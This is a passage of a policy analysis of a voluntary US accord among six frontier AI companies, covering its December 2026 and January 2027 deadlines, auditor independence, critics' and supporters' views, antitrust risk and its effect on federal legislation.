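The accord had no deadlines at first. The administration set up a task force to follow it through, and the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed dates with them. The table combines the White House's statement, as reported by Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), with the account in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

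| Date | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process and timetable for internal controls | How much the announcement must contain |
| January 31, 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for the controls | How strict they must be |
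| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

The companies will write the minimum standards. The word "internal" suggests that each will write its own, but "minimum" could mean a level that all six share, and the published commitments don't settle this. They also don't give any government agency the job of approving the text. Members of the task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, can ask questions at meetings but have no stated power to reject a standard as too weak.

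The companies have 59 days from the meeting to finish the standards. HHS had about as long to choose its encryption methods, but it could borrow from NIST, and nothing comparable exists for controlling frontier models. The companies will therefore most likely write down what they already do. A committee of outsiders would also have nothing to borrow from, but it would have less reason to be satisfied with the companies' current practices.

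The order of the steps is odd too. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may agree to a scope and a fee without knowing what it will check. The board committees are supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, so a committee that met in mid-January might have only plans to review.

Only one of the accord's five commitments, announcing a process for controls, involves telling the public anything. The companies can keep the standards, the auditors' findings and the committees' conclusions private. The accord neither adds nor removes a disclosure duty. California's reporting rules still apply, and the accord would fail SB 53's equivalence test because it requires no reports.

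SB 53 could unintentionally give the accord some legal force. If a large developer copied its accord standards into its published framework, those standards would become enforceable, so a cautious lawyer would advise keeping the two documents separate.

### Who may audit, and on what terms

Auditors have made the sharpest comments on the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the commitment with assessments of very different quality. An audit firm might assess controls it had helped to design, or accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

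Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties, publish their methods and submit to outside review. Schellman sells AI assessments, so it would gain from rules that shut out less qualified competitors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, another auditor acknowledges this interest and argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut.

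Developers could shop for lenient auditors, as critics said of the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill, so the argument can be right even though it is self-interested. One remedy is to license auditors, as in the FRONTIER Act. ISO's standard for certification bodies shows that a private committee can at least specify what auditors need to know.

Some private organisations are trying to fill the gap with their own schemes. Desai mentions one from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which pairs an established security audit with technical tests of AI agents. The tests are repeated every quarter, which suits models that change often. A signatory could adopt such a scheme, but nothing in the accord would count against one that didn't. Desai also warns that very expensive assessments would exclude smaller developers. In that case, the six signatories could profit from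 a strict common standard, as Salop and Scheffman's argument about rivals' costs would predict.

### How critics and supporters see the accord

Connor Martin, who helped run the government committee that reviews foreign investments, compared the accord with that committee's agreements with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. No one could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet and set standards.

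The December deadlines make some of the commitments easier to verify, since a company either hires an external auditor by December 31 or doesn't. They don't help verify the content of the controls, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meetings.

Martin also argues that the accord leaves the companies' incentives unchanged. Safety work competes for money and computing power with work that makes models more capable and attracts customers. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, and companies in that position will invest in safety only if failures cost them more than slowing down would. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, drew a similar conclusion and called for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

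Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but accepts that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A practical argument for this view is that Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, and the companies agreed within about two months to dates that a statute would probably have set a year or more ahead.

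Signatories disagree with the White House about how much the accord settles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Standards written by competitors

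The promise to meet and set joint standards may matter more than the four layers. Six competitors would write these standards without representatives of customers, workers, academics or the public. The standards would not qualify as consensus standards under Circular A-119, so federal agencies would have no duty to prefer them to their own. An agency or Congress could still adopt them.

Companies that write standards together also risk antitrust lawsuits, as the steel conduit makers learned. Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust rules so that laboratories could cooperate on safety. Martin thinks the president's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would leave meetings between laboratories alone, though the accord contains no waiver. Such a signal wouldn't bind the courts or stop an excluded rival from suing, as Carlon did.

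### Whether the accord delays binding rules

The accord lacks the legal effect of the table saw makers' voluntary standard, since no statute requires an agency to drop a rule because of it. Any effect on Congress would be political. Experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that the accord could weaken support for strict rules, especially because it covers six of the largest US AI companies, which is fairly close to the whole industry.

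In a slightly modified version of the worked example, a binding federal law would cost a developer 9 a year and the accord costs 1, so the developer saves 8 for each year that the accord delays the law. The developer would profit from signing whether or not it sincerely wanted better safety, so signing alone is little evidence of its motives.

The signs are mixed on whether federal legislation will follow the accord. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for such legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made an earlier House report's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". But members of Congress put forward the stronger December bills after the accord, and the signatories' dates fall just as Democrats take control of both houses.

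The companies' minimum standards are due on January 31, and their content could affect those bills. If the published standards set measurable limits, lawmakers will have something to improve on and a better idea of what is feasible. If the standards describe only procedures, or stay private, supporters of a binding law can cite that as evidence that self-regulation was not enough. A company that wants to avoid such a law therefore has some reason to publish a standard that looks demanding. Readers will find it hard to judge from the text whether the standard is demanding, unless the company also publishes how often its controls fail.
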